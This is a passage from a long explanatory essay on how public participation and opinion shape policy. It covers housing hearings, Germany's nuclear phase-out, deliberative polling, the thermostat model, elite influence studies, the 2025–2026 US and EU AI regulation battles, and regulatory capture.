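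The speakers were 59 years old on average, compared with 51 for other registered voters. Only 43% were women, compared with 51% of the other voters. Speakers had voted in about half of elections, and the other voters in about a quarter. Party registration did not differ between the groups. The file did not record who owned a home, so the team checked property records for the 85 speakers in one town, Arlington. Renters made up 39% of the town but only 22% of the speakers.

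The speakers' opinions also differed from those of local voters. Of all comments, 63% opposed the proposed housing and fewer than 15% supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in the same places chose to keep a state law that helps developers build affordable housing. In Cambridge, 80% of voters supported the law, but only 40% of comments supported new projects.

These figures measure slightly different things, since a person can consistently support affordable housing in general and object to a particular badly designed building. But that is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap, which appeared in many towns. Einstein and colleagues attribute it mainly to incentives. The neighbours of a new building bear most of the traffic and noise, while the benefits are spread across everyone who needs a home, including people who don't live in the town yet. The rules probably add to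 the imbalance, because Massachusetts towns must send notice of a hearing to nearby property owners, and a tenant next door may never receive one.

Recruiting a more typical mix of ages and sexes would not necessarily have changed what officials heard. Age did not predict whether a speaker opposed the housing, and women who spoke were slightly less likely than men to support it. The bigger problem was that people with something to lose were more likely to attend than people with something to gain.

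Many of the speakers were well informed. They cited zoning law, described streets that already flooded and found faults in developers' traffic studies. One man had commissioned his own traffic study. Their knowledge could improve a building's design, but it didn't make them more representative. This is a problem for defenders of public hearings, and also for Brennan, because a test of knowledge about zoning might well have selected the same people.

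The pattern also appears outside Boston and on issues other than housing. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, used AI to transcribe more than 25,000 city council meetings held in 115 Californian cities between 2015 and 2024. They matched over 100,000 speakers to voter records from 2018 onwards. About one registered voter in 1,000 spoke in a given year. Non-Hispanic white people made up 62% of speakers but 46% of other registered voters. Speakers were also four years older on average and more likely to be men, Democrats and homeowners, although the home ownership gap was only four percentage points.

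Making it easier to attend did not solve this. During the pandemic, most of the cities let residents speak by video or telephone, and many later stopped, at different times. Martin and Venugopal used the differences in timing to estimate the effect of remote access. Ending it reduced the number of speakers but did not clearly change who spoke, although there was some evidence that speakers' ages changed.

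The public may not mind much that participation is unequal. In a survey of 13,619 people in 57 cities, de Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer found that people preferred to hear from homeowners and longtime residents. Telling them about the inequality made them only slightly more willing to hear from a renter.

This evidence counts against relying on hearings, not against wider participation. In Massachusetts, far more people took part in the referendum than in the hearings, and a majority supported the affordable housing law. Similarly, a few determined neighbours have less influence over a data centre decision when a town lets everyone vote than when it counts speakers at a meeting. But even a local vote with full turnout leaves out people elsewhere who would use the data centre's services, and future residents who might benefit from the taxes it pays.

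### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany's decision to close its nuclear power stations is a hard test of the claim that wider participation leads to better decisions, because the public strongly supported it and economists have since estimated its costs. A centre-left government had agreed to close all reactors by 2022, but Angela Merkel's government later postponed the last closures into the 2030s. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and amid large protests, Merkel returned to the earlier date. Eight of the seventeen reactors closed almost immediately, and the last three closed in April 2023. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out.

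In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2017 about German power plants, electricity demand, weather and fuel prices, then used it to predict each plant's hourly output with and without the closures.

Nuclear output fell by an average of 53 terawatt-hours a year, or 38%. Hard coal replaced more than half of it, and most of the rest came from imports and gas. Burning the extra fuel released more fine particles and other pollutants, which Jarvis and colleagues estimated killed more than 1,100 additional people a year. They calculated the annual cost as follows, in 2017 dollars:

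| Effect of the phase-out | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Higher operating costs | $1.6 billion |
| Climate damage from carbon dioxide | $1.8 billion |
| Deaths from air pollution | $8.7 billion |
| Illness from air pollution | $0.2 billion |
| Lower accident risk and less nuclear waste | −$0.2 billion |
| Total, allowing for rounding | about $12.2 billion |

The number of deaths comes from pollution models, since nobody can trace a single death to a particular plant. Using a second method, based on air-quality monitors near the plants, the team estimated the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion, which implies about 540 deaths a year at the same value per life. They considered the two results consistent, although one is twice the other. They preferred the higher figure because its method covers more pollutants and models how pollution travels.

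The total also depends on the value of a statistical life. Jarvis and colleagues used $7.9 million, and using an OECD figure of $3 million instead would reduce the total to $6.4 billion. If the phase-out sped up the growth of wind and solar power, the total would also be lower. Under the team's assumptions about that growth, it would be $10.4 billion with the $7.9 million value.

The 2022 journal version by Jarvis and colleagues, which uses data up to 2019, gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, explains that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost nuclear power after the team allowed for faster investment in renewables. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* analyzes hourly generation data and also reports additional emissions, illness and deaths. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* puts the total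 at 24,000 premature deaths, but WePlanet is a campaign group, and if its figure covers the years since 2011, it implies a higher annual toll than the economists' figure.

Supporters of the phase-out can reply that it removed a small chance of a catastrophe. In 2020, Jarvis and his co-authors calculated that the phase-out would break even if Germany had otherwise faced a one-in-three chance of an accident on the scale of Fukushima over 21 years. This assumes that the reactors would otherwise have closed ten years later, which puts the cost of the phase-out at about $250 billion over that period, and it uses a high estimate of $750 billion for the cost of Fukushima.

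The actual risk was almost certainly far lower. The team cites an estimate that the world's reactors have a 50% chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of those reactors, so its share of the risk over 21 years would be about 1% at most. Even if the phase-out cost only €3 billion a year, the lowest published figure, the break-even chance would be nearly one in ten.

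A very cautious person might still prefer the phase-out, because a nuclear accident could force a whole region to evacuate, whereas pollution deaths are spread across the country. That is a judgement about acceptable risk, which a cost-benefit analysis cannot refute. But to make that judgement properly, people need to know that closing the reactors first would also cause deaths. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that many Germans did not appreciate this, because nuclear accidents are highly visible and deaths from air pollution are not. Fukushima may have pushed millions of people towards the same error at once, like the misleading news coverage in the jury example.

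Another defence is that the harm came from the order of the closures. Germany could have closed the same reactors with far fewer deaths if it had shut its coal plants first, and public support for ending nuclear power did not require the government to leave coal until later. *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?* (2024) argues that nuclear power is too expensive for Germany's future supply, but that is mainly an objection to building new reactors. Most of the cost of the old ones had already been paid, and they were cheap to run. The debate has continued since the reactors closed. Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026) reported in November that experts were calling for a new direction in German energy policy, with nuclear power as a solution.

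The German case is good evidence that a large and lasting majority can support an expensive mistake about technology, but weaker evidence that experts would have chosen better. Before the final decision, Merkel appointed an ethics commission that included scientists, business people and church leaders, and it too recommended ending nuclear power within a decade. If the government had left the decision to a panel it appointed, that panel might have made the same choice as the public.

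### How people's views change when they deliberate

Deliberation experiments test whether people judge differently after they have had time, information and a chance to hear other views. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the American political scientist James Fishkin, researchers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to a discussion lasting a day or more. Participants read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and put questions to experts who disagree with one another. They then answer the survey questions again.

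One of the best-measured examples is America in One Room, which brought more than 500 registered voters from across the country to Texas for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and colleagues (2021) reported the results in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* A control group did not attend but answered the same questions before and after the event, so the researchers could account for the effect of news events.

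Before the weekend, 79% of the Republicans wanted undocumented immigrants to have to return to their home countries before applying to live and work legally in the United States. Afterwards, 40% did. Democrats became less keen on some expensive proposals from their own side, such as giving every newborn child a government bond. These shifts are much larger than the effect of Battiston and colleagues' short political statements, which changed opinions about AI by a few percentage points.

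The experiment shows that many people hold even strong partisan opinions less firmly than polls suggest. But a change of opinion is not necessarily an improvement, and nobody can check an immigration policy against a correct answer. The weekend combined reading, discussion and meeting opponents in person, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Participants may also have picked up the organisers' idea of a reasonable position, although advisers in both parties provided the briefing material.

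The effect of deliberation depends a great deal on who takes part. In an experiment in Colorado, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie formed separate groups of people from liberal Boulder and people from conservative Colorado Springs. Each group discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) reports that the groups generally became more extreme, and that their members' private opinions became more alike. Page's equation gives reason to worry about this, because a discussion that removes differences of opinion also removes the chance for errors to cancel out.

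Deliberation can also produce agreement on some questions but not others. In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) had 28 Montréal residents rate and rank images of streets for a project on AI in city planning. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria but did not end their disagreements, and they found it harder to agree on whether a street was inclusive than on some more visible qualities. The group is too small to establish how common this is, but a weekend of discussion is unlikely to settle what purposes people want a technology to serve.

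Well-designed deliberation addresses part of Brennan's objection, because participants have a reason to learn and are much better informed when they answer. A random sample also avoids the bias of a planning meeting if enough of those invited agree to come. But deliberation cannot inform people who don't take part. If 500 Germans had spent a weekend in 2011 studying coal pollution and decided to keep the reactors, the government would still have had to persuade the rest of the public.

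## How public opinion reaches policy

Even a well-informed public can improve policy only if politicians act on what it wants. Responsiveness, or how far policy moves towards what the public wants, therefore affects how much harm withdrawal can do. If politicians ignored the public completely, withdrawal would do no harm because taking part would achieve nothing. If they followed opinion polls exactly, people who never voted or attended a hearing would still have influence, because pollsters interview them too. Withdrawal does the most harm between these extremes, where politicians respond mainly to the voters and issues that could lose them their seats.

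### Elections and anticipation

*Dynamic Representation* (Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson, 1995) describes two ways in which public opinion changes policy. In electoral replacement, voters remove some politicians, and their successors make different laws. In rational anticipation, politicians who want to keep their jobs work out how current opinion will affect the next election and adjust their policies beforehand. Over several decades of American policy, the House of Representatives responded mainly through anticipation and the Senate mainly through replacement. Senators serve six-year terms, so most can safely wait before reacting to a change in opinion.

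Both replacement and anticipation were at work after the midterm elections of November 2026. Replacement had given Democrats control of Congress, and Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, was already anticipating the next vote. In a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, he described the time before the 2028 presidential election as a "two-year audition" and named AI safety as one of three priorities, alongside affordability and accountability (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

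Replacing politicians is a crude way for voters to influence AI policy, because they choose one candidate for every issue at once. Most voters in 2026 named the economy or the state of democracy as their main concern, so the new majority could not tell from the result what voters wanted on AI. Politicians who anticipate voters' reactions can respond to a single issue, but only if they expect enough people to remember it when they vote. People who never vote have little influence through either route, and American campaigns can identify them because states record who voted, though not how they voted.

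### The thermostat model

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops once it is warm enough. His model, in *The Public as Thermostat* (Wlezien, 1995), starts from this equation:

R = P* − P

P is the current level of policy, such as the amount a government spends on defence. P* is the level the public prefers. R is the relative preference, meaning how much more or less the public wants than it is getting. Surveys usually measure R, because they ask whether the government does too little or too much. From one year to the next,

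ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP

where Δ means "change in". Demand for more policy rises if people want more than before or if the government does less. It falls when the government acts.

The other half of the model is the government's response. In its simplest form, policy moves in proportion to the previous period's relative preference:

ΔP(*t*) = *g* × R(*t* − 1)

The number *g* measures how strongly the government responds. Soroka and Wlezien's *Degrees of Democracy* (2010) uses a fuller version that also allows for other influences, such as which party governs.

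Suppose the strictness of AI law is 60 on some scale and the public wants 100. One government closes half the gap each period (*g* = 0.5), and another closes a twentieth of it (*g* = 0.05). In period 3, an accident raises the public's preferred level to 120.

| Period | Level the public wants (P*) | Policy, responsive government | Demand for more (R) | Policy, unresponsive government | Demand for more (R) |
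|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 62 | 38 |
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 63.9 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 120 | 95 | 25 | 65.7 | 54.3 |
| 4 | 120 | 107.5 | 12.5 | 68.4 | 51.6 |
| 5 | 120 | 113.8 | 6.3 | 71.0 | 49.0 |

Under the responsive government, demand falls from 40 to 10, jumps after the accident and falls again. It falls because people have got most of what they wanted, so a drop in demand for AI regulation after Congress passed a law would not show that the public had lost interest. Under the unresponsive government, demand is higher at the end than at the start.

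Wlezien tested the public's half of the model on American spending from 1977 to 1991. In annual surveys, people said whether the government spent too little, too much or about the right amount on defence and on five social areas, including health and education. He measured R by subtracting the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little". He could not observe P* directly, so for defence he used changes in how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union.

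For every 1% by which Congress raised defence appropriations after inflation, net support for more defence spending fell by 2.7 points, other things being equal. Net support otherwise tended to rise by about 11.5 points a year, so appropriations had to grow by roughly 4.3% a year (11.5 ÷ 2.7) to keep it steady. The 2.7-point estimate is based on only fifteen yearly observations, but it is fairly stable. Leaving out 1981 and 1982, when appropriations rose fastest, reduced it only to 2.46.

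People responded much less to social spending. A 1% rise in the total for the five areas reduced net support by 0.18 points, and Wlezien found no reliable response for most individual programmes. He thought people had heard that Ronald Reagan was cutting social programmes but had little information about each budget. Knowing the general direction of spending may be enough for people to respond to changes in the total. In the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, Stuart Soroka accepts that research portraying the public as uninformed is partly correct, but says the public's preferences as a whole often respond sensibly to changes in policy.

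AI regulation probably resembles the small social programmes more than the defence budget. People may know that Congress has not passed a major AI law but not know what their own state requires. Soroka and Wlezien also argue that federalism weakens the public's response because people cannot easily tell which level of government did what.

The model also shows why polls on AI regulation are hard to interpret. The share of Americans who wanted more regulation rose between December 2025 and October 2026. They may have wanted stricter rules than before, or they may have thought that governments had loosened the existing ones. The first explanation seems more likely because few people follow state AI laws, but answers to a question about wanting "more" or "less" regulation don't show which is right.

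### Average citizens, the affluent and interest groups

The thermostat model treats the public as a single body, although politicians may listen to some people more than others. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, tried to measure whose wishes influence policy. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in US policy. They used the answers to estimate support among people at the median income, whom they called average citizens, and at the 90th percentile, whom they called economic elites. They then checked whether the government made each change within four years.

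They also recorded where powerful interest groups stood on each proposal:

Alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

F is the number of groups strongly in favour plus half the number somewhat in favour, and O is the same for groups opposed. With two groups strongly in favour and none against, alignment is ln 3, or 1.1. With ten, it is ln 11, or 2.4, so each additional group adds less to alignment than the one before.

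Gilens and Page first estimated the effect of each group's preferences alone, then put all three into one statistical model. A larger number means a stronger link with what the government did:

| Whose preferences | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The apparent influence of average citizens almost disappeared once Gilens and Page accounted for the preferences of organised interests and affluent people, defined as those at the 90th income percentile. They concluded that ordinary people usually get the policies they want only when one of these groups wants them too. By their estimates, the government adopted about 18% of changes that a fifth of affluent people supported and about 45% of those that four-fifths supported. The level of support among average citizens made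 almost no difference. Newspapers reported this as proof that America was an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page had not used that word for their findings, and people at the 90th percentile are well off rather than billionaires.

Bashir (2015) argues that the method could not support such a strong conclusion. The preferences of average and affluent citizens correlated at 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. When two groups nearly always want the same thing, few cases reveal which one politicians followed. Bashir simulated data with these properties and gave average citizens a true effect of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In over a fifth of the simulations, the method still estimated their effect as practically zero. The published result was about 40% as likely under a true effect of 0.41 as under the reported effect of 0.03.

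Affluent citizens often do not get the policy changes they want either. When at least 80% of them favoured a change, it happened 52% of the time, compared with 47% when at least 80% of average citizens favoured it. The full statistical model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, counted how often affluent and middle-income people disagreed. Majorities of both groups took the same side on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or 90%. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%, the same split that Bashir found.

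The 47% figure refutes the claim that the rich almost always win, but it doesn't show that average citizens and the affluent have equal influence, because a group can win often without having any. The government adopted only 588 of the 1,779 proposals, so a group that opposed every one would have got its way 67% of the time. Bashir acknowledges that when the two groups disagreed, average citizens favoured the status quo more often. The affluent more often wanted change, which is harder to achieve, so winning 53% of the disputes is more impressive than it looks.

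Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, makes a different objection. Two groups can differ in how much they support each policy but agree on which policies they like best. Suppose 70% of affluent people and 55% of average citizens support one tax change, while 50% and 35% support another. Both groups prefer the first change, despite the 15-point gap in support for each. A government that paid attention only to the affluent would therefore often give average citizens their preferred option too. This coincidence matters less to someone who cares about the quality of policy than to someone who thinks people have a right to influence it, since it can end whenever the two groups' interests diverge.

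The finding about interest groups is more reliable. Their positions had almost no correlation with what average citizens wanted, so the statistical problem that Bashir identified affects it much less. The finding does not mean that business always wins. Bashir reports that Gilens and Page found roughly equal influence per group for business organisations and mass-membership groups such as labour unions, but the data included more business groups. Pollsters tend to ask about proposals already in the news, so the 1,779 questions leave out most of the technical decisions that the public never hears about.

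### How often state policy matches majority opinion

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) examined 39 policies across the American states, on issues including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. National surveys interview too few people in small states to measure opinion there directly, so Lax and Phillips estimated how views varied with people's characteristics and where they lived, then used census figures to calculate likely support in each state.

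States were more likely to adopt a policy when more people there supported it, but policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. Both findings would hold if, for example, 55% of people supported a policy in one state, 65% in a second and 75% in a third, and only the third adopted it. The state with the most support would have the policy, but majorities in the other two wouldn't get what they wanted.

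State policy matched majority opinion about as often as a coin toss would, roughly half the time, but states were more likely to adopt a policy when more of their residents supported it. Lax and Phillips found that policy was too responsive to party and ideology. Liberal states often went further left than their voters wanted, and conservative states further right.

State policy matched majority opinion more often on issues that received more attention. This supports the idea that an engaged public has more influence, although attention may also be greatest where advocates have already built strong support. Interest groups had more effect on whether mismatched policies leaned left or right than on how many mismatches there were.

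For AI, nobody can yet make such a calculation from the polls described earlier, because "more regulation" is not a policy that a state either has or lacks. A legislator could satisfy that demand with a strict licensing law or with a requirement to publish a safety plan. Public opinion can push legislators to act while leaving the choice of policy to the people involved in writing it.

### The moratorium that the Senate rejected

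In the United States, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. Since 2025, the main federal dispute over AI has been whether Congress should use this power against state AI laws.

Congress had already tried and failed to write general AI rules. In 2023, Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, organised nine closed forums on AI for technology executives and other invited guests. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) list the bills that then failed despite support from both parties, including proposals on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg, who had urged him to meet in public, think the secrecy contributed because it kept the press and the public from understanding the proposals.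 Secrecy can explain only part of the failure, since Senate committees also held public hearings on AI in the same period.

In May 2025, House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have blocked many state rules without replacing them with federal ones. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

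Polls generally showed that voters opposed the moratorium, so the result matched public opinion. But the moratorium was a small part of an enormous bill and had been public for less than two months, so few senators are likely to have feared losing their seats over it. The organised opposition was more visible. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did seventeen Republican governors, child-safety groups, and musicians who wanted to keep state protections against AI copies of their voices.

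Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, decided the outcome by abandoning a compromise she had negotiated with Cruz. Supporters of the moratorium then expected to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it, so the 99–1 result greatly exaggerates how much senators agreed. The influence of organised groups explains the outcome better than general public opinion does, though in this case state officials and advocates were among the winners and large technology companies were among the losers.

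Two months earlier, Congress had shown that it could pass a law about AI. The Take It Down Act requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including images made with AI. It passed the House by 409 votes to 2. The harm was easy to understand, and hardly anyone with influence wanted to defend it.

### Pre-emption without Congress

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state enforcement of AI laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were circulating new language, which they hoped to attach to the annual defence bill. They gave up in early December for lack of support.

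President Trump then used powers that did not require a vote. On 11 December 2025, he signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It also reports that in July the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sought comments on a statement that federal law could override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

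Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, has consistently argued that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to do this. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but it can make the law expensive to keep, because the state has to pay for a court case and may lose federal money.

Public opinion does not explain Trump's order. Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI, and Congress had just refused, for the second time in a year, to pre-empt state AI laws. Trump had little electoral reason to follow the polls, because the Constitution does not allow him to run for president again. His party still had elections to win, but few people then ranked AI among their main concerns.

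### What the states did

While Congress did not act, several states passed laws of their own:

| State | What happened | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| California | The governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one in September 2025 | Makes developers of the most advanced models publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| Texas | Legislators dropped most of a broad first version and passed a narrower law in 2025 | Bans certain deliberate uses of AI, such as encouraging self-harm |
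| New York | Legislators passed a bill in June 2025, and the governor signed it in December after negotiating changes | Imposes duties close to California's |
| Colorado | Legislators passed a broad law in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect | Relies mainly on notices to people affected by AI decisions |
| Illinois | Legislators passed a bill in spring 2026 | Requires more transparency and accountability for the largest models |

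Public concern may help explain why so many states acted, including some under Republican control, but not why California, Texas, New York and Colorado all ended up with weaker rules than legislators had first proposed or passed. No poll showed that voters wanted weaker rules. Companies had lobbied against the stricter versions, and governors worried about driving the industry away. Some of the changes may also have improved poorly drafted bills, so the weaker rules do not prove that companies got their way at the public's expense.

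Colorado is the clearest case of policy moving against opinion. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the federal Justice Department sued over its 2024 AI law, and the state rewrote the law before a court had ruled on either suit. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office, so partisan conflict within the state cannot explain the retreat. Pressure from organised interests and the federal government is a better explanation, but not the only one, because businesses and the governor had complained since 2024 that the law was hard to apply.

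### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that combined federal rules with pre-emption. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists its main requirements for developers of the most advanced models: disclose how they manage risks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. In return, the draft would limit state regulation for three years.

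Critics objected to the compromise for several reasons. One safety group said that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the compromise "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A ceiling prevents states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones, which a floor allows.

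Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill would stop states from creating new duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children and apply their general laws. A summary by Representative Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), describes a federal power to restrict a model that poses an imminent risk of catastrophe, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day.

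By mid-September, no AI safety bill had enough support to pass. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump had called concerns about AI a "hoax". The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that companies could regulate themselves and that America would lose its lead over China if there were a moratorium on AI development. Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that week.

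Party conflict is an incomplete explanation, because the leading bills had sponsors from both parties. Besides the FRONTIER Act, these included one bill that would have created a federal testing programme and another that would have required a "kill switch" for powerful models. Republican leaders also disagreed with most of their own voters, who thought that AI was developing too fast. The leaders could ignore that view as long as few people based their vote on it. Many people agreed that something should be done but not on what, since supporters of regulation could each back a different bill, and pre-emption divided Democrats and safety advocates.

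### After the midterm elections

Democrats will take control of both chambers when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). AI became an issue in their contest for Senate leader within weeks. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Schumer, promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and a joint committee on AI (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Hickenlooper suggested a select committee and asked the party to consider banning AI systems from improving themselves without human control.

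The wording of the FRONTIER Act may also change. On 19 November, sixteen days after the elections, Trahan published a new summary calling for "floor preemption", which would let stronger state laws stand. Opinion on AI had not changed much since September, but her party was about to take control of the House, which gave members who disliked the original preemption clause more power to change it. The shift is therefore better evidence that voters influence policy by replacing politicians than that politicians suddenly responded to the polls, even though voters had mostly replaced those politicians for other reasons.

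Any bill must also get past the president, as Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Hickenlooper expects the Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats. Even if all 56 voted for a bill, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, in which opponents block a vote by prolonging debate, and eleven to reach the 67 that override a veto. An override also needs two-thirds of the House. Londono hopes this will lead to a light-touch law, but it could equally lead to no law.

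In early December 2026, no federal statute overrode the states' AI laws, and Congress had still not passed a general law on the safety of advanced AI. The public had wanted more regulation throughout. That may have made pre-emption harder to pass, but it had not been enough to get a federal law through a divided system where opponents could block it at many points.

### The European Union acted with less public pressure

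Differences in public opinion probably don't explain why the European Union passed a general AI law in 2024 and the United States did not. Battiston and colleagues found majority support for political intervention across the United States, Germany and Italy combined, but the main parties in all three barely campaigned on the subject. So voters probably didn't put much pressure on European politicians either.

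The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the sole right to propose most EU laws, so its officials could put AI on the agenda in 2021 without waiting for a party to campaign on it. They also wanted to prevent the 27 member countries from each writing a different law. Companies that wanted a single set of rules in Europe therefore had to accept new duties to get it. The American moratorium of 2025 offered companies relief from state rules without new federal duties.

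Organised interests still influenced the European law. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the large models behind chatbots, partly to protect young European AI companies. The final Act included such rules, but the strictest apply only to the most powerful models. The European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

The Act shows that when the public pays little attention, officials as well as industry can shape policy, if those officials have the power to propose laws and their own reasons to use it. But the public then depends on officials to keep wanting what it wants. American voters have lacked that agreement since 2025, because the president opposes the regulation that most of them favour, and they have little chance to act on the disagreement between elections.

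## How regulatory capture and public disengagement are related

When few people follow an issue, the firms it affects meet less opposition and may be able to shape regulation in their favor. Critics call this regulatory capture, but they also use the term for almost any rule that seems too favorable to business. Without a stricter definition, nobody can tell whether public disengagement leads to capture.

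### What counts as capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler treated regulation as a product that governments supply and industries want to buy. Only a government can force people to pay taxes and obey rules, so a firm profits if it can direct that power. Stigler thought an industry might want subsidies, barriers to new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products, or fixed prices. In his view, an industry usually acquires the regulation it is under, and governments design and run that regulation mainly to benefit the industry.

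Stigler's evidence was much weaker than this claim, as Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler found that in the 1930s, American states set stricter limits on truck weights where railway freight routes were short, which is where trucks competed most directly with trains. Railways using the law against a rival would explain this pattern, but a legislature that cared only about safety could also have produced it, because states with long routes may have had sparser populations, so that heavy trucks endangered fewer people. Within a decade or so of Stigler's article, the United States had also deregulated airlines and trucking, removing the kind of protection that he thought industries acquired.

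Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, offer a more careful definition. Capture occurs when regulation, as written or as applied, consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

1. Say what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough that someone could show them to be wrong.
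2. Show that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A motive is not enough, and neither is the fact that an industry gained. These tests separate capture from events that look like it, as with a proposed safety test for AI models:

| What happens | Is it capture? |
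|---|---|
| Companies lobby against the test, and the agency adopts it anyway | No, because policy did not move |
| Companies prove that the test misses dangerous models, and the agency adopts a better one | No, because persuasion served the public |
| The agency and the companies reach the same sound conclusion independently | No, because they honestly agree |
| The agency drops a useful test after a budget cut that the companies had no part in | No, because the companies gained without causing the change |
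| Companies repeatedly get useful tests dropped by threatening to sue or by offering officials jobs | Yes |

The requirement to define the public interest is the hardest to meet for AI. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy experts in early 2024 what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, and the experts named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but every other goal, such as innovation or transparency, came up in fewer than half. In a ProMarket article, Carpenter suggests using the laws Congress has passed as the standard, so that an agency is captured if industry leads it away from what the law intended.

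That yardstick is less useful when industry influences the legislature itself. When Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one, companies had plainly worked to bring that about. The change moved policy towards industry if the first law is the standard, but not if the second is. Anyone who calls this capture needs independent grounds for thinking that the first law served the public better. Capture is a plausible explanation, but nobody has proved it.

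Capture also varies in degree. Suppose a rule would bring the public a net benefit of $5 billion without industry influence. If industry pressure reduces the benefit to $2 billion, Carpenter and Moss call the capture weak, because the public is still better off with the rule than without it. If the pressure turns the benefit into a loss, they call the capture strong, and the government should scrap the rule or start again. They think that weak capture may be common and that people often mistake it for strong capture.

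Stigler mainly had in mind rules that kept competitors out. Carpenter and Moss argue that in recent decades companies have more often wanted rules weakened or left unenforced, and they call this kind of capture corrosive. In one of their examples, which resembles the current dispute over AI, federal banking agencies declared in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the national banks they supervised.

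The remedy for regulatory capture depends on the kind of capture. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that large technology companies are likely to shape any law written specially for AI, so governments should rely mainly on general laws against fraud and harm. This is a reasonable response to the risk that big companies will use regulation to shut out small ones, but it does not help if the companies want no AI law at all, since they would largely get that outcome.

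### Money, shared outlook and information

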